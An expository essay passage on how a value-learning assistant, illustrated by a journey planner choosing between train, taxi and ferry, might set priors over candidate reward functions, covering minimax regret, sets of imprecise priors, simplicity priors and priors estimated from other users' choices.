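Suppose a ferry opens to an island that a person could never reach before, so their past behaviour gives no evidence about how much they would like it. If staying at home is worth 0 and the island is worth something between −L and U, going can lose up to L and staying can miss out on up to U, so minimax regret favours the ferry if U is larger than L. If the island's value has no limits, both possible losses are infinite and the rule favours neither. Lazzati and Metelli prove with a small example that every policy can tie in this way. Worst-case methods usually avoid the problem by limiting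 every reward to between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli point out that it is unclear what bias this introduces compared with other limits.

The journey planner seems to avoid the problem, because w can't go below 0 or above 1. But we still have to decide how the rewards of different candidates compare. Suppose r is between 1/3 and 3, and a taxi saves 10 minutes for an extra $12. We can write each candidate's reward in three ways without changing any of its preferences:

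| Fixed at 1 for every candidate | Reward | Largest regret from booking | Largest regret from declining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar | rT + M | 8.7 | 18 | books |
| A minute and a dollar together | wT + (1 − w)M | 6.5 | 4.5 | declines |
| A minute | T + M/r | 26 | 6 | declines |

If the taxi costs $8, the assistant books it in the first two cases and declines it in the third. Uniform priors over r, w and 1/r produced the same three decisions earlier. Instead of choosing which quantity is uniform, the assistant now has to choose which unit is worth the same to everyone.

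### Sets of priors

If any choice of a single prior seems arbitrary, the learner could use a set of priors instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an argument by Jake Chandler that draws on Bertrand's paradox. If we suspend judgement about a quantity r, we should also suspend judgement about 1/r, and for each we should treat intervals of equal length alike. No single prior does this for both r and 1/r, but the set of all priors does.

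Another argument starts from small improvements. An extra cent settles a choice between bets on a fair coin, but it need not settle one between bets on an unknown coin. A set of priors can represent this. Suppose action a is worth 1 under R₁ and 0 under R₂, and action b is worth the reverse. If the probability of R₁ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the advantage of a over b ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. A bonus of 0.05 for a shifts that range to −0.15 to 0.25, so which action is better still depends on the prior. Action a is better under every prior only once the bonus exceeds 0.2.

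A defender of single priors can reply that someone unmoved by a small bonus hasn't worked out their probabilities, and that a computer should be able to. This reply is fair when the evidence supports a definite probability that is hard to calculate. When there is no evidence to calculate from, the reply assumes that there is a definite probability to work out, which is the point in dispute.

Norton rejects single priors for complete ignorance because complete ignorance has more symmetries than any distribution can satisfy. Suppose an assistant knows only that r is positive, and its prior has to stay the same both when minutes are exchanged with dollars and when they are exchanged with cents. The prior must then give zero probability to a minute being worth between a cent and a dollar. Applying the two exchanges repeatedly shows that every other range must also have zero probability, so the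 total is zero instead of 1.

Norton doesn't think sets of priors solve this. He imagines someone who learns that a coded message means "not sea" instead of "sea". If they were completely ignorant, their degree of belief in the message should stay the same. But exchanging every claim with its negation turns a probability distribution into something that no longer adds up as probabilities do, so the set of all distributions changes too. He instead proposes assigning the same degree of ignorance to every claim that logic leaves open. This may describe complete ignorance well, but Bayes' rule can't revise it, so a value learner couldn't start learning from it.

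Another argument for imprecise probabilities begins with symmetry itself. A device at the centre of a sphere fires a particle in a random direction. It seems that rotating a region of the surface shouldn't change the probability that the particle hits it. But a theorem from 1947 divides the surface into four sets of points, A, B, C and D. One rotation takes B onto B, C and D combined, which implies that C and D have probability zero. Another takes C onto A, B and C combined, which implies the same for A and B. Yet the particle has to land in one of the four sets. Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne concluded in 2022 that such sets have imprecise probabilities.

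Goodsell and Nebel (2025), in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, show that the contradiction remains even without numbers. They assume only that adding the same separate region to both sides doesn't change which side is likelier. By symmetry, B is as likely as B, C and D together. If we add A to both, then A and B together are as likely as the whole surface. Removing A and B from both sides then makes C and D together as likely as the empty region. But the other rotation implies that C and D together are as likely as the whole surface, so the whole surface would be as likely as the empty region. Keeping the symmetry therefore requires giving up the assumption about adding regions, and then single numbers can satisfy the symmetry too.

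They find a better argument in the weaker principle that rotating two regions together doesn't change which is likelier. This implies that we can't compare some regions, but it also conflicts with everyday judgements about what is likely, so they are inclined to reject it. Their objections seem right, but involve sets of points so irregular that they have no area. A value learner with a finite list of candidates never has to deal with such sets, and the arguments from reciprocals and small improvements don't rely on them.

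### What a set of priors costs

A learner with a set of priors can rule out any action that is worse than some other action under every prior. In the table of actions a, b and c, suppose the probability of R₁ can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Then b is worse than c under every prior, but a is better than c under some priors and worse under others. To choose between a and c, the learner needs another rule, such as minimax regret, or it can ask the person. If the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, the learner can't rule out b either.

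The learner can lose reward this way over several decisions. Suppose, in an example adapted from one the encyclopedia takes from Adam Elga, that one booking is worth 15 under R₁ and −10 under R₂, and a second is worth the reverse. Together they are worth 5 whichever candidate is right. But each alone has an expected reward anywhere from −10 to 15, depending on the weights, so the learner may decline the first, then the second, and end up with nothing. Elga concluded that a rational person has precise probabilities. Others reply that some decision rules for sets of probabilities forbid declining both, or that the same trouble arises with any goods we can't compare. The learner can avoid the loss by considering both offers together, but it often won't have information about the second when it decides on the first.

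The widest sets also prevent learning. If the probability of w = 0.8 can be anything from 0 to 1, it can still be anything from 0 to 1 after a thousand trips by train. If it starts between 0.1 and 0.9, five train trips in a row raise the whole range above 0.97. But someone has to choose 0.1 and 0.9, and symmetry doesn't provide these numbers either. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) studies a compromise that Giacomini and Kitagawa's method also uses. The compromise keeps one prior for whatever the data can identify, so that learning proceeds as usual, and allows every prior within each feasible set.

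New information can widen a set of probabilities. Suppose a survey gives a 50% probability that the person prefers saving time, and the person has ticked the first of two boxes on a form. The assistant has lost the labels, so it considers every probability from 0 to 1 that the first box meant "time". Once it takes the tick into account, its probability that the person prefers time also ranges from 0 to 1, as it would if they had ticked the second box. The philosopher Roger White used a similar case to argue against imprecise probabilities. Defenders answer that reasonable people with different opinions about the labels would also end up disagreeing about the person. That seems right, but it means the assistant may be better off not looking at the form, which is awkward for a learner that relies on asking questions.

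### Simplicity, or evidence about people

A learner that wants a single prior can choose one for reasons other than symmetry, such as caution. Babic's *A Theory of Epistemic Risk* measures how risky a probability is by how much its accuracy depends on which possibility is true. Equal probabilities minimise this risk only if errors in every direction count as equally bad. In one of Babic's examples where they don't, the safest probability for a claim is 0.42. Babic is concerned with how bad it is to hold inaccurate beliefs. A value learner that also adjusted its prior for the practical harm of mistakes would count that harm twice, because it already accounts for it when comparing expected rewards.

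Simplicity is another possible basis for the weights. Equal weights are impossible for an infinite list of candidates, but a prior that halves a candidate's weight for each extra bit of description still works, because weights such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. It also limits the effect of near-copies, since w = 0.2137 takes longer to describe than w = 0.2.

Using the prior means assuming that people's wants are short to describe in the language we happen to use. For example, valuing a minute at $2 can be written as r = 2 or, at greater length, as w = 0.667. If the description of w = 0.2 is 10 bits shorter than that of w = 0.8, the prior makes w = 0.2 1,024 times as probable. Six more train trips than coach trips are enough to overcome this, but nothing can overcome such a difference within a feasible set.

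Simplicity can also be dangerous when it means leaving rewards out. Ng and Russell's penalty, which favours reward functions that are non-zero in only a few states, amounts to assuming that a person doesn't care about anything their behaviour hasn't revealed. A robot with this prior might tidy a shelf perfectly while giving no weight to whether it knocks over a lit candle.

A value learner can instead use evidence about people to set the weights. *An empirical approach to symmetry and probability* argues that predictions from symmetry succeed for empirical reasons, even for coins, and that without evidence, no symmetry has to constrain even our initial probabilities. For the journey planner, this suggests estimating how w varies among other users and using that distribution as the prior for a new user.

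The other users' records may have the same gap as the new user's. If a thousand people all accepted the train for $5 and refused the taxi for $30, each has a w between 1/3 and 3/4, but the records don't show how those values are spread within that range. The assistant learns more if different people face different prices. Suppose it offers a random sample of these users a ferry that saves 10 minutes for $10, and 40% accept. If they choose reliably, about 40% of the thousand have w above 1/2. Repeating this at other prices reveals the distribution, even if each person answers only once.

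The assistant can then convert this prior from w to r without changing any probability, and it has a reason for its weights that someone could check. But it has to assume that the new user resembles the others. Perhaps 40% of all users would take the ferry, but 70% of those who travel with small children would. If the new user has a child and a budgeting app, the assistant may know of too few users with both, and its designers will have to judge which fact matters more.
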